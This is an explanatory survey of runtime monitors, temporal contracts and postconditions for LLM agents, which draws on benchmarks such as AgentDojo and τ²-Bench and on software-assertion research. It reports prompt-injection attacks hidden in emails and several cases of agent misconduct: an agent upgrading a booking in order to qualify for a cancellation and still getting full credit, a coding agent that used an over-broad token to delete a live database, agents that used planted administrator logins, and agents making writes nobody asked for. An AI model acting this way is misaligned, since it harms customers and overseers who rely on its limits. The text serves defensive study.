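The two automata differ in an important way. Once the confirmation automaton reaches "broken", nothing the agent does later can repair the trace. A rule with this feature is a safety property: every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. In symbols, if Γ is the set of acceptable traces and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, then

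σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

The refund rule is not a safety property. As long as the session continues, the agent can still pay.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has only the steps so far to go on, and the program may stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let an unacceptable run continue just because a later step might correct it. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt a run can't enforce any other kind of rule.

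Under the refund rule, for example, the trace is in violation just after a cancellation, before any refund. A monitor that had to prevent this would block every cancellation, including those that a refund would have followed a moment later. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Most agent monitors send the program an error message instead of halting it, but this doesn't extend the range of rules they can enforce.

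Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. "Pay the refund within ten minutes of cancelling" is a safety property because it is violated at a definite moment if the refund is late, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result to account for events that a monitor can observe but not prevent.

Designers can partly handle obligations. Elkoussy and Perez check rules that need a later event by scoring the complete trace after the run ends. In *MENTOR* (2026), a rule can list what the agent must do before it reports that it is done, and the monitor suggests calls that would bring it closer to finishing. If the agent has to make a call to end the task, "no ending while a refund is due" is a safety property, and the monitor can block that call. This still doesn't guarantee the refund, since the passenger may hang up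 or the agent may run out of steps. A monitor that can add actions could pay the refund itself, but it would need the right amount.

### ContrAgent's contracts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, by Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, presents a system called ContrAgent that uses temporal rules both to block an agent's calls and to score finished traces. Its rules are built from interaction predicates, yes-or-no tests that ordinary code evaluates at each of the agent's actions. Some test a single fact, for example:

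- Call(T): the agent calls tool T.
- OutHas(T, p): the result of tool T matches the text pattern p.
- In(p): the input to the model matches p.

Other rules compare a number with a limit, such as how many times the agent has called a tool or the amount in a refund request. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the limit is $42, and the monitor blocks a $50 refund even though the agent has the required approval.

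Each contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee, as in the warehouse-robot example by Damera and colleagues, but here both are temporal formulas. The assumption covers tool results, user input and permissions. At each point in the session, a contract has one of three verdicts:

- IDLE means that the assumption has failed and can't recover, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- FAIL means that the guarantee has failed and can't recover, while the assumption still could hold.
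- ACTIVE covers every other case, including an obligation that the agent has yet to meet.

When the session ends, the trace is complete and the verdicts become final. The contract is IDLE if the trace violates the assumption and FAIL if it satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee. A final ACTIVE means the agent kept the contract.

Xiao and colleagues also give four short traces in which each call is legitimate but the sequence isn't, such as a third transfer where the limit is two. A guard that checks one call at a time misses all four, and ContrAgent catches them. However, one of the four formulas doesn't match its description. As described, the rule requires a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. The formula includes only two kinds of call, apparently the sending and the confirmation, and not the reading. It would block an unconfirmed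 message even if the agent had read nothing untrusted, and it would allow a message if the user confirmed before the agent read the untrusted content.

### A session step by step

The two airline rules make two contracts. The confirmation contract has no assumption, and a "yes" in the passenger's message counts as confirmation. The refund contract assumes that the cancellation tool never returns an error. Suppose the agent does the following:

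| Event | Confirmation contract | Refund contract |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up RES123 | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Agent tries to cancel RES123 | FAIL, call blocked | ACTIVE |
| Agent asks the passenger to confirm | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Passenger answers "yes" and agent cancels | ACTIVE | ACTIVE, refund due |
| Agent writes "Your trip is cancelled" | ACTIVE | ACTIVE, refund still due |
| Session ends | ACTIVE | FAIL |

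The first attempt to cancel would break the confirmation rule permanently, so ContrAgent blocks it and removes it from the trace, which returns the contract to ACTIVE on the next line. After the real cancellation, the refund contract stays ACTIVE because the agent could still issue the refund. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any open obligation. If the agent still doesn't issue the refund, the verdict is FAIL, but the passenger has already lost the booking.

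A designer could instead require the refund as the next action, G (cancel → X refund). ContrAgent would then reject the message "Your trip is cancelled" and prompt the agent to issue the refund first. The agent could still stop without paying, as in Schneider's example of the seller.

If the cancellation tool returns an error, the assumption fails permanently and the refund contract becomes IDLE. That verdict seems right while the booking still exists, since the airline owes no refund. But if the agent tries again, succeeds and never pays the refund, the verdict is still IDLE, and nobody learns that the refund is missing. It would be better to drop the assumption and count only successful cancellations as events that require a refund.

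### Four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues evaluated ContrAgent on four benchmarks, one with a live agent and three with recorded runs. In the live test, SOPBench, agents in seven customer-service domains must follow a written procedure. Some tasks are permissible under the procedure and others are not. With gemini-2.5-flash as the agent and 40 tasks per domain, the averages were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
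|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent's advantage grew with the number of conditions. On permitted tasks with ten or more conditions, an agent with the procedure in its instructions completed 18%, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, written instructions blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

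ContrAgent's live result of 98% is a poor guide to how many violations the contracts would detect elsewhere. SOPBench supplies its procedures as graphs of conditions with exact thresholds, which suit this method better than a company's prose policy would. ContrAgent also did less well on recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. It caught about 75% of the unsafe runs overall and only 55% for gemini-2.5-flash, the lowest share. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to conditions that the contracts don't cover. For 19 of the 23 models, ContrAgent raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe runs.

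The second benchmark, AgentDojo, tests attacks in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. ContrAgent's contracts block a call if its target came from a tool result and isn't one of the task's legitimate targets. In recorded runs from 22 models, this cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with 0.8% false alarms. But the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a monitor in real use wouldn't have. Contracts derived from the recorded attacks reduced the share to 1.7%, though Xiao and colleagues tested them on those same attacks.

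R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules, such as "no payment without approval", on the same records and flagged 24% of the unsafe ones and 16% of the safe ones. They conclude that most of the unsafe cases, such as bad advice or privacy leaks, leave no sign in the sequence of calls. ContrAgent's predicates can also match patterns in text, and its contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risks. Much of its higher score probably comes from this close fit with the benchmark.

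Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded τ²-Bench traces from four models against 37 policy rules. They counted a task as a success only if all four attempts reached the right result without breaking a rule. In the airline domain, GPT-4.1 reached the right result in all four attempts on 40% of tasks, but did so without breaking a rule on only 28%. For Claude 3.7, the figures were 36% and 0%.

Claude 3.7's violation-free success in the airline domain is zero mostly because of one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. The model broke this rule in 97 to 99% of the traces that reached the right result. Without the rule, its violation-free success in the airline domain rises to 26%. A count of violations gives little idea of the harm unless someone also decides how much each rule matters. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones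 may break the rules less often.

### What the trace leaves out

A temporal rule can refer only to events that the monitor records. Kekatos and colleagues checked recorded AgentDojo runs against their five general rules, which require approval before risky types of action. The rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks in GPT-4o runs, but also 29% of the harmless runs. In AgentDojo the user writes only one message, at the start, so no run contains an approval of a proposed action. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, regardless of what had happened before it.

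More informative traces allow better rules. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In one run, the recipient is a supplier from the past transactions. In the other, the account number appears only in an attacker's email. A rule that checks whether the recipient appeared in earlier account data reduced false alarms on the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but also lowered the share of attacks caught from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates are rough because there were only 25 harmless banking runs.

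In recorded runs from τ-bench, Kekatos and colleagues found that passengers gave explicit permission before a change to the booking in 58% of the airline runs with one model and 47% with another. But passengers give this permission in conversation, not in a tool call, and a predicate that checks for "yes" will also accept a "yes" to "Shall I check whether you can cancel?"

ContrAgent's τ²-Bench contracts also omit policy rules that need facts from the airline's database. On AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call, for instance because the agent put the attacker's text in its reply. In the rest, the tool calls' arguments were legitimate values, so the monitor had no suspicious target to block.

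Someone also has to decide which events count as each action. In *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, Kannan, Kim and colleagues left this to the program's designers, who know its details. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its predicate covers every way to send one, including obscure ones. For the airline, a predicate for "modify the flight" that covers only the modification tool would miss Claude's second loophole, cancelling and rebooking.

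The upgrade before a cancellation is easier to name:

G (upgrade → G ¬cancel)

This forbids any cancellation after an upgrade, which is too strong, because the passenger is entitled to cancel if the airline cancels the flight itself. It is also too weak if the trace covers only one session. The passenger can upgrade today and call again tomorrow to cancel, when the monitor starts with an empty trace and the reservation shows an ordinary business-class booking. To catch this, the airline would have to keep the original cabin in the reservation record and give the monitor a predicate that reads it.

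## What postconditions leave unsaid

Unlike rules about traces, which constrain an agent's steps, a postcondition describes the result, and even one written by a competent programmer can accept a wrong result. Eiffel's standard library has a routine called merge_right, which inserts a second list into a list, just to the right of the first list's cursor. The cursor can be on any element, before the first one (position 0) or after the last. If the first list is b, a, r, t with the cursor on the r, inserting o, n, e gives b, a, r, o, n, e, t.

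Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, quote the routine's postcondition:

```
count = old count + old other.count
index = old index
```

Here "old" marks a value from before the call, "count" is the number of elements, and "index" is the cursor's position. The merged list must have as many elements as the two original lists combined, and the cursor must end where it started.

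The routine has a bug that makes it insert the other list one place too late when the cursor is before the first element. Merging "un" into "fold" should give "unfold", but it gives "funold". The postcondition still holds because the result has six letters and the cursor is still at 0. Any other six letters, such as "zzzzzz", would also satisfy it if the cursor stayed at 0.

Polikarpova and colleagues replace both lines with a single one:

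```
sequence = old (sequence.front (index) + other.sequence + sequence.tail (index + 1))
```

"Sequence" is the list's contents in order, and + joins sequences end to end. The front runs up to and including the cursor's position, and the tail is the rest. With the cursor at 0, the front is empty and the tail is all of "fold", so the only acceptable result is "unfold". An automatic testing tool found the bug using this postcondition.

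### Frame conditions and modify clauses

The new postcondition specifies the order of the elements but no longer covers the cursor. A routine could merge the lists correctly, then move the cursor to the end or empty the other list, and still pass. To rule these out, the contract needs a frame condition, which states what the operation must leave unchanged.

Programmers can write frame conditions as ordinary postconditions, one for each item that stays the same, as in "index = old index". But there are usually far too many such items, a difficulty that McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969 and that is known as the frame problem. In an example from *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, a robot drops an object, and someone has to state that the object keeps its colour. According to *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance*, describing n actions and m facts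 in classical logic takes about n × m such statements. One airline agent has 15 tools, so if the airline's records had 40 fields, there could be up to 600 statements, nearly all of them obvious.

A modify clause avoids this by naming the only things an operation may change. For merge_right, Polikarpova and colleagues write "modify sequence", so neither the cursor nor the other list may change. Their software translates the clause into ordinary postconditions that the computer can test. Other contract languages have similar clauses. *AutoFrame* (2018) mentions "modifies" in Dafny, the program that checks Soteria's plans, and "assignable" in JML, a contract language for Java.

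Modify clauses can be wrong too. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) describes an automatic analysis of the clauses in Polikarpova and colleagues' version of the library. Some clauses listed items the routine never changes, and a few left out items it does change. The analysis found only a few errors, and the findings caused some controversy within the team.

*AutoFrame* proposes to infer the clauses from the code instead. This saves effort, but an inferred clause lists everything the code changes, even by mistake. If a bug in merge_right emptied the other list, the inferred clause would permit it.

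### Completeness depends on the model

Polikarpova and colleagues start by giving each class a model, a small set of mathematical values that describe its state from a user's point of view. The list's model has two parts, a sequence and an index. Other properties follow from these, such as the count, which is the length of the sequence. A modify clause therefore needs to cover only two items for each list.

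They call a postcondition and its modify clause complete if the model's state before the call determines its state afterwards. For a call inserting "un" into "fold" with the cursor at 0, the original contract accepts any list of six elements, but the complete contract accepts only "unfold" with the cursor at 0.

A contract that is complete for one model may be too weak for another. Eiffel's lists inherit from a more general class of containers, whose model is a bag. In a bag, the number of copies of each element matters but the order doesn't. If the list were also modeled as a bag, the postcondition "the new bag contains the elements of both old bags" would be complete, because it determines the new bag exactly. But "funold" and "unfold" contain the same letters, so the buggy result would still satisfy the postcondition.

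Polikarpova and colleagues don't insist on completeness. They treat it as a safeguard against forgetting an important property.

### Testing the same code under two sets of contracts

To measure the benefit of stronger contracts, Polikarpova and colleagues took 21 classes from the standard library, which programmers had used for more than 20 years. They left the code unchanged and kept the preconditions, except those of twelve routines that insert nodes into trees. They then wrote new postconditions and invariants, along with 278 modify clauses.

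A testing tool then called the routines with random inputs and looked for contract violations. It tested each class in 30 sessions of 80 minutes under the ordinary contracts and another 30 under the strong ones. This took 1,680 hours of computing and produced nearly 87 million test cases.

| | Ordinary contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults in the code | 48 | 103 |
| Faults found only with these contracts | 7 | 62 |
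| Violations of postconditions | 11% | 42% |
| Violations of invariants | 33% | 33% |
| Ratio of specification to code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The counts exclude mistakes in the contracts themselves. The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 different faults as bugs to fix. The seven faults found only with ordinary contracts are not evidence of a weakness in the strong ones. Four of them, for example, require tree operations that the strong contracts' stricter preconditions forbid.

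One of the new faults was in a routine that stores a value at a given position in an array, extending the array if necessary. The routine should fill any new positions in between with default values, but in one situation it skipped a position. The ordinary postcondition checked only that the new value was in place.

Eleven of the faults violated checks that the software generated from annotations such as modify clauses. Polikarpova and colleagues think ordinary contracts could not practically catch these faults, because writing such checks by hand would be extremely laborious. But most of the gain came from postconditions that described the intended changes more fully.

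Strong contracts also made faults easier to trace. In one class for sets, the routine that replaces an element could introduce a duplicate. The ordinary contracts didn't detect this. The test failed only later, when the removal routine deleted one of the two copies, so the error report pointed to the wrong routine. Twelve failures were delayed in this way under the ordinary contracts, compared with one under the strong contracts.

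Writing the strong contracts took about a person-month, plus a week of preliminary tests to correct them. That is about four faults per person-day. Postconditions made up two-thirds of the new specification text.

The people who wrote the contracts had also developed the method, and one of them was Meyer, who invented Design by Contract. But a bachelor's student repeated the exercise on nine classes of a C# library that had no contracts. This took about 50 hours, plus eight to learn the method. Testing found nine faults, which the library's developers never assessed. Both libraries consist of data structures such as lists and trees, whose correct behaviour is well understood. Polikarpova and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be harder to apply elsewhere.

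### A stronger postcondition for the airline agent

The postcondition "the reservation is cancelled and the refund is issued" resembles the original contract of merge_right. It is correct and useful, but it leaves most of the outcome unspecified. An agent could satisfy it and also cancel the passenger's other trip, email the itinerary to a stranger, or give itself access to more accounts. The formal success condition that He and colleagues give for cancelling RES123 is weaker still, because it requires only that the reservation's status be "cancelled" in the final database.

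A stronger version for a reservation r could look like this:

```
status[r] = "cancelled"
payments[r] = old payments[r] + refund (old paid[r] − fee, old method[r])
modify status[r], payments[r]
```

The second line requires exactly one new refund in the reservation's payment record, for the correct amount and to the original payment method. The modify clause forbids changes to the passenger's other bookings, everyone else's bookings, and the remaining fields of r.

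The cabin is one of the fields that the frame condition compares with their values before the run, so the condition detects an upgrade made only to qualify for cancellation. He et al. describe a run in which an agent upgraded one reservation to business class, then cancelled it and a second one without checking whether any flights had been flown. *τ²-Bench* gave the run full credit because the final database matched the expected one.

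The contract above has a mistake, though. Cancelling a reservation should make its seats available again, and the modify clause doesn't allow the seat counts to change. A correct cancellation would therefore violate the contract. The corrected version needs another postcondition for every flight f on the reservation, and a longer modify clause:

```
seats[f] = old seats[f] + passengers[r]
modify status[r], payments[r], seats[f]
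```

Tests on *τ²-Bench* would not reveal the mistake, because its cancellation tool never releases seats. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang confirmed this by checking the tool against a written contract in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026). A log message in the tool's code reads "Seats release not implemented!!!", but the agent never sees it. The benchmark's grading can't detect the problem either. It produces the expected database by running a reference solution with the same faulty tool, so the seats remain unreleased in both that database and the agent's.

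Bellibatlu and colleagues had trouble writing frame conditions for these tools. Their notation could protect a whole collection of records but could not exempt a single record. Banning changes to reservations would have conflicted with the cancellation itself, so they used a weaker condition on an unrelated collection. For a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line, they had to choose both frame conditions themselves because no documentation stated what the tool leaves unchanged.

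Real databases also record details such as the time of a change or a new refund number, so the modify clause has to permit these changes too. The contract is then no longer complete, since the state before the call doesn't determine the refund number, but this rarely matters.

### Effects outside the booking records

Even a complete contract for the booking records would miss some of what an agent can do. The agent could email a passenger's itinerary to a stranger, or look up another passenger's address and include it in a reply, without changing those records.

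Permissions are another gap, because databases usually store accounts and access rights separately from the application's own data. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran scripted mistakes on several database systems and then restored the data from a minimum backup. On MySQL, the restore recovered all the protected records but left in place an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created. The backup covered only the application's data, and a frame condition over the same data would also have missed the account.

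A field can also have the right value when the effect it represents hasn't happened. Bellibatlu and colleagues found an example in AgentDojo, a calendar tool that, according to its description, stops a cancelled event from appearing in the calendar. The tool sets the event's status to "cancelled", so a postcondition on the status would pass, even though the functions that list events still return the event.

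The airline could add outgoing messages, access rights and a log of every lookup to its model. Each addition would close a gap, but there would be no definite point at which the model was finished, whereas the list's model was finished after two items.

### Where the analogy with a list breaks down

Nothing else normally changes the list while merge_right runs, but other customers constantly change an airline's database by booking and canceling while the agent works. The postcondition "everything else is unchanged" would therefore be false on almost every run, usually through no fault of the agent.

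A monitor can avoid this problem by examining only the agent's own writes, which the trace records. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates agents this way on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal and a set of writes that the user has authorised. The unauthorised writes are

W \ (A₁ ∪ A₂)

where W is the set of successful writes in the trace, A₁ is the set of explicitly authorised writes, and A₂ covers one kind of bookkeeping, marking an email as read while handling it. The backslash means "except those in". A₁ and A₂ together work like a modify clause for the task.

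In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a technical fault. Four of the eleven models achieved this goal but also commented on a related internal ticket, which nobody had asked them to do.

An unauthorised write occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure overstates how often an agent finishes a job and does something extra, because it includes ambiguous requests. On those requests the agent should ask a question first, so any write before the question counts as unauthorised, and the goal counts as met whatever the agent does. On clear requests, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) included an unauthorised write. Newer models may do better.

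People also disagree about what a request authorises. Three volunteers judged 106 possible writes from these tasks without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78. Everyone can agree that "unfold" is the correct result of a merge, but whether an assistant should also update the related ticket depends on the office.

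Checking the agent's writes has its own weakness, because the trace records only the calls and their replies. The weather tool described by Shi and colleagues also stores the user's city, and the trace doesn't record that change. Comparing the database before and after would reveal it, but wouldn't show whether the agent or someone else caused it.

Some conditions are also hard to test. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' audit of *τ²-Bench*, 96 of 180 checks were inconclusive because the trial calls never reached a state in which the condition could be tested. That was in a simulation whose code anyone can read, but a real airline also depends on banks and partner airlines whose records it can't inspect.

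### Partial frames from sandboxes, permissions and comparisons

An airline can protect much of its data without a complete model. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (W., 2026) counts sandboxes, permission gates and file comparisons among the parts of an agent's contract, and all of these can serve as partial frame conditions.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside, including things that nobody thought to list. This suits an agent that edits a copy of a program. But a refund has to reach the passenger's bank, so the payment tool must work outside the sandbox, and its effects need some other check.

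Permissions limit what the agent can change. Kaya and colleagues describe an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent at a company called PocketOS was working in a test environment when its login details failed. It found an access token with overly broad rights in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database and backups. The provider recovered the data from its own backups. A postcondition for the original task would probably not have covered the live database, but a token restricted to the test environment would have protected it.

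Kaya and colleagues also tested how much restricting permissions helps. They gave six small open models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems, and compared the default permissions with a restricted set based on the vendors' advice. On most systems, the restricted permissions stopped the agent from dropping whole tables but still let it delete individual records, as ordinary work often requires. The restrictions eliminated the loss of original records on two systems and left it almost unchanged on four others.

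An airline would face the same difficulty. An agent's account that is allowed to cancel RES123 for one passenger is usually also allowed to cancel RES456 for another. Permissions can also fail if the agent obtains someone else's access. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted rights, agents used an administrator's login that Kaya and colleagues had planted in the data.

Comparing the data before and after a run can cover individual records, but it happens after the damage is done. The test system in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) saves the complete final state of each run to identify damage. It treats deletions and outgoing messages as damage that the agent's own tools can't reverse. An airline could restore a deleted booking from a backup if a comparison revealed the loss, but it couldn't take back an email.

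The airline also can't rely on the agent to report what it changed. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent gave no usable account of the damage, mostly because it had run out of turns.

The comparison must also use the right data. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, reports that the scoring function in *τ-bench* calculates the expected result by resetting the live database and running the reference solution on it, but never restores the agent's version. The first score isn't affected, because the function records the agent's result before the reset. Chen's own program, however, scored each run again after the session, and so compared the reference solution with itself. It reported a matching database in 4,194 of 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded calls on a clean database, the number fell to 2,883.

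The airline could give the agent access only to the passenger's own reservations, and only during the conversation. This protects other customers without requiring a list of their records. A check before each write can then protect the passenger's other trips. Messages need a separate check of their recipient and content before the agent sends them.

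## How often written checks catch the fault

A check helps only if someone has thought of the right condition, usually before anything has gone wrong. Polikarpova and colleagues could write complete postconditions because programmers agree on what a list should contain after a merge. *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990) covers a harder case, in which programmers wrote checks for complicated programs without knowing where the faults were.

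### Twenty-four students and eight programs

All eight programs in the experiment read a set of radar reflections, tested them against a list of mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. One condition, for example, holds if any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. Different programmers had written the programs for an earlier experiment, and each program had passed an acceptance test, so the remaining faults rarely showed.

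Twenty-four graduate students, three for each version, wrote the checks independently. Using only the requirements, they first wrote checks that any correct program should pass. Each student then received the code of one version and added more checks. Leveson and colleagues ran the modified programs and recorded which checks detected an error.

In a study by Leveson and colleagues, students wrote more than 800 checks. Of these, 34 were effective, and only 4 of the effective ones came from the requirements alone. The students found 12 of the 20 faults the researchers already knew about, six with the checks and six by reading the code while deciding what to check.

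The figure of 34 in 800 understates how well the checks did, because most of a program usually works and a check on correct code has nothing to detect. The 12 faults out of 20 are a better measure, though 20 is a small number and some students did far better than others. The comparison between the two stages isn't quite fair to the requirements, because the students had already thought about the problem once by the time they saw the code.

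The checks also did some harm. Some raised false alarms, and some students introduced new faults into the programs along with their checks.

### Why checks failed

Leveson and colleagues found that some checks missed faults because they tested the wrong property, some because they tested a useful property in the wrong place, and some because they called the program's own faulty code to compute the correct answer.

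The airline's checks could have the same mistakes. Suppose its software calculates the hours since booking but ignores time zones. It reads a booking made at 9:00 in New York as one made at 9:00 in London, which is five hours earlier. A booking that is 22 hours old then appears to be 27 hours old, and the agent wrongly refuses to cancel it. A check that the age isn't negative would miss the fault because it tests the wrong property. A check just before the cancellation would be in the wrong place, because the agent refuses before reaching it. A check that recalculates the age with the same function would also get 27 hours and confirm the refusal.

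One student avoided this last mistake by writing a complete second program with a different algorithm and comparing the two results. This helped much less than one would expect, because in 67 of 80 failures the two programs failed identically and the comparison showed no difference.

The chance of a missed error is

P(missed) = P(program wrong) × P(check wrong in the same way | program wrong)

If the two programs made unrelated errors, the check would repeat the program's errors no more often than its ordinary error rate. With an error rate of 1% for each program, at most one input in 10,000 would produce an undetected error. But if the check repeats 67 of every 80 errors, or 84%, that rises to 84 inputs in 10,000. The 1% is only an illustration, and the 84% comes from one student's check, so it isn't a general rate. Still, the result shows that a different author and a different algorithm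 don't guarantee different errors. Both programmers worked from the same requirements and may have made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

### Faults that voting missed

Checks inside a program can also catch faults that comparing whole programs misses. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and chooses a result by vote. Researchers had compared 28 versions of the interceptor program on a million random inputs before the students wrote their checks. The checks revealed six faults that this comparison had missed.

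Leveson and colleagues' explanation is that voting compares only final results, while a check can examine intermediate values. If one version of the airline's software calculates a booking's age as 30 hours and the others correctly get 40, all of them reject the cancellation and the vote is unanimous. A check on the age itself could reveal the fault before it affects a passenger whose booking is 20 or 30 hours old.

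Grading an agent only by the final database has the same weakness, so *τ²-Bench* gave full credit to the run with the upgrade and the two unchecked cancellations.

### Assertions and defects in real projects

Experiments with artificial faults have given higher detection rates. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, 2015) summarises one by Shrestha et al., who made small changes to Java programs and counted how many of the resulting errors each kind of check caught. Java's built-in checks caught 11%, and assertions caught another 53%. But an experimenter who changes "<" to "≤" in a working program knows what the program did before the change, whereas Leveson's students had no correct version to compare with. The combined 64% is therefore probably closer to what checks can achieve when the people writing them already know the right behaviour.

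In a study of ordinary software, *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006) examined two Microsoft components and found that files with more assertions for their size had fewer faults for their size. According to Microsoft's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, the team looked for code whose developers had used many assertions consistently. This made the measurement easier, but such developers may also be careful in other ways.

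Casalnuovo and colleagues studied 69 popular C and C++ projects with 35 million lines of code and at first found slightly fewer bugs in functions with assertions. *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects* describes a fault they then discovered in their measuring tool. To identify the changed function, the tool read the header that Git prints above each change. When a change adds a new function, that header often names the function above it, so the tool could attribute the new function's assertions to the wrong function.

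With a better tool and a better way of recognising bug fixes, the small benefit disappeared. Each added assertion was now associated with about 3% higher odds that a function had a bug. Even that effect is negligible, because assertions accounted for roughly 0.015% of the variation in whether functions had bugs, while the number of developers accounted for about 10%. Casalnuovo and colleagues found no evidence of a general effect in either direction. In functions with few developers, the link between assertions and bugs was somewhat stronger, accounting for 2.25% of the variation.

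*Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* (2021) compares defect rates in the test code of two telecom systems written in Java. The rates were almost the same in one system, 8.69% with assertions and 8.74% without, but in the other they were 13.78% with assertions and 11.23% without. These results are weak evidence about run-time monitoring, because an assertion in test code checks the outcome of a test and doesn't check the program while customers use it.

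Such correlations can't show whether assertions prevent bugs. Programmers may add assertions to the code that worries them most, which would make assertions appear harmful. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that developers who know a function well add more assertions to it, which could make assertions appear helpful even if they do nothing. Assertions also expose bugs that would otherwise stay hidden, so a project that uses them may record more bug fixes while delivering better software. Assertions could therefore have a real benefit even when the correlation is near zero.

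An experiment that assigns only some programmers to use assertions would avoid most of these problems. Müller et al. ran two such experiments with graduate students and found that programs written with assertions were slightly more reliable, but the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

### Wrong contracts in a mature library

A check can also be wrong. When Polikarpova and colleagues tested Eiffel's standard library against its ordinary contracts, they found 75 different faults, 15 of which were in the contracts rather than the code. Both faults found in one class, which steps through the elements of a collection, were in the contracts.

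Only a small share of the roughly 1,800 contract clauses in the 21 classes were wrong, but they produced a fifth of all the faults that the tests reported. A wrong contract wastes some of a programmer's time during testing, but in an airline's monitor it could stop a passenger from cancelling when they are entitled to.

The count of 15 also leaves out contracts that were too weak, such as the ordinary one for merge_right, because a test reveals a wrong contract only if the contract rejects something the code does.

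The stronger contracts that Polikarpova and colleagues wrote caused no such false reports after the preliminary tests. The researchers weakened any new contract that prohibited behaviour the comments, old contracts and common knowledge of data structures didn't clearly prohibit.

An airline could similarly run new safety predicates on recorded conversations before letting them block anything. But the rule of always weakening a predicate when in doubt would be riskier there. The airline policy doesn't clearly prohibit upgrading a ticket and then cancelling it, so designers who followed the rule would leave that loophole open.

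### The Ariane 5 dispute

The best-known argument over whether a written check would have prevented a particular failure concerns the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, at a cost of some $500 million. Its navigation software, which came from the older Ariane 4, tried to store a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's sideways speed, as a 16-bit integer. The value was larger than 32,767, the maximum for such an integer. Nothing in the program handled the resulting error, so the navigation computers shut down. The calculation was for aligning the navigation system before takeoff and had no use during the flight.

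The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They concluded from their analysis that the horizontal bias, one of the other three, could never become too large. That was true for the path of Ariane 4 but not for the different path that Ariane 5 flew.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane*, blame the reuse of software without a specification. An obscure document mentioned the limit on the horizontal bias, but the code did not. They propose a precondition for the conversion routine:

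```
horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

Jézéquel and Meyer think a written precondition would probably have prevented the Ariane 5 crash. Testing might have exposed the violation, since programmers normally turn assertions on then. A check during flight could also have caught the error, but they concede that the limited computing power would probably have ruled this out. They rely mainly on the reviewers, who would have compared every call with the precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 could exceed the limit.

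Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts almost every step of this argument. The engineers thought the overflow was practically impossible, so they had little reason to write a precondition against it. If they had written one, reviewers would have needed to understand the whole system, read the code, and examine this assertion closely among many others to catch the fault. They would also have needed the flight path of Ariane 5, which the project had deliberately left out of the navigation unit's specification. The tests didn't reproduce the new flight conditions either, so they wouldn't have triggered the assertion.

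Garlington asks five questions about the review, which would have caught the fault only if the answer to all five was yes. If each answer had an 80% chance of being yes, given a yes to the ones before it, the review would have had about a 33% chance of catching the fault. For a better than even chance, each yes would need to be about 87% likely. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody can measure them for a project that never used contracts.

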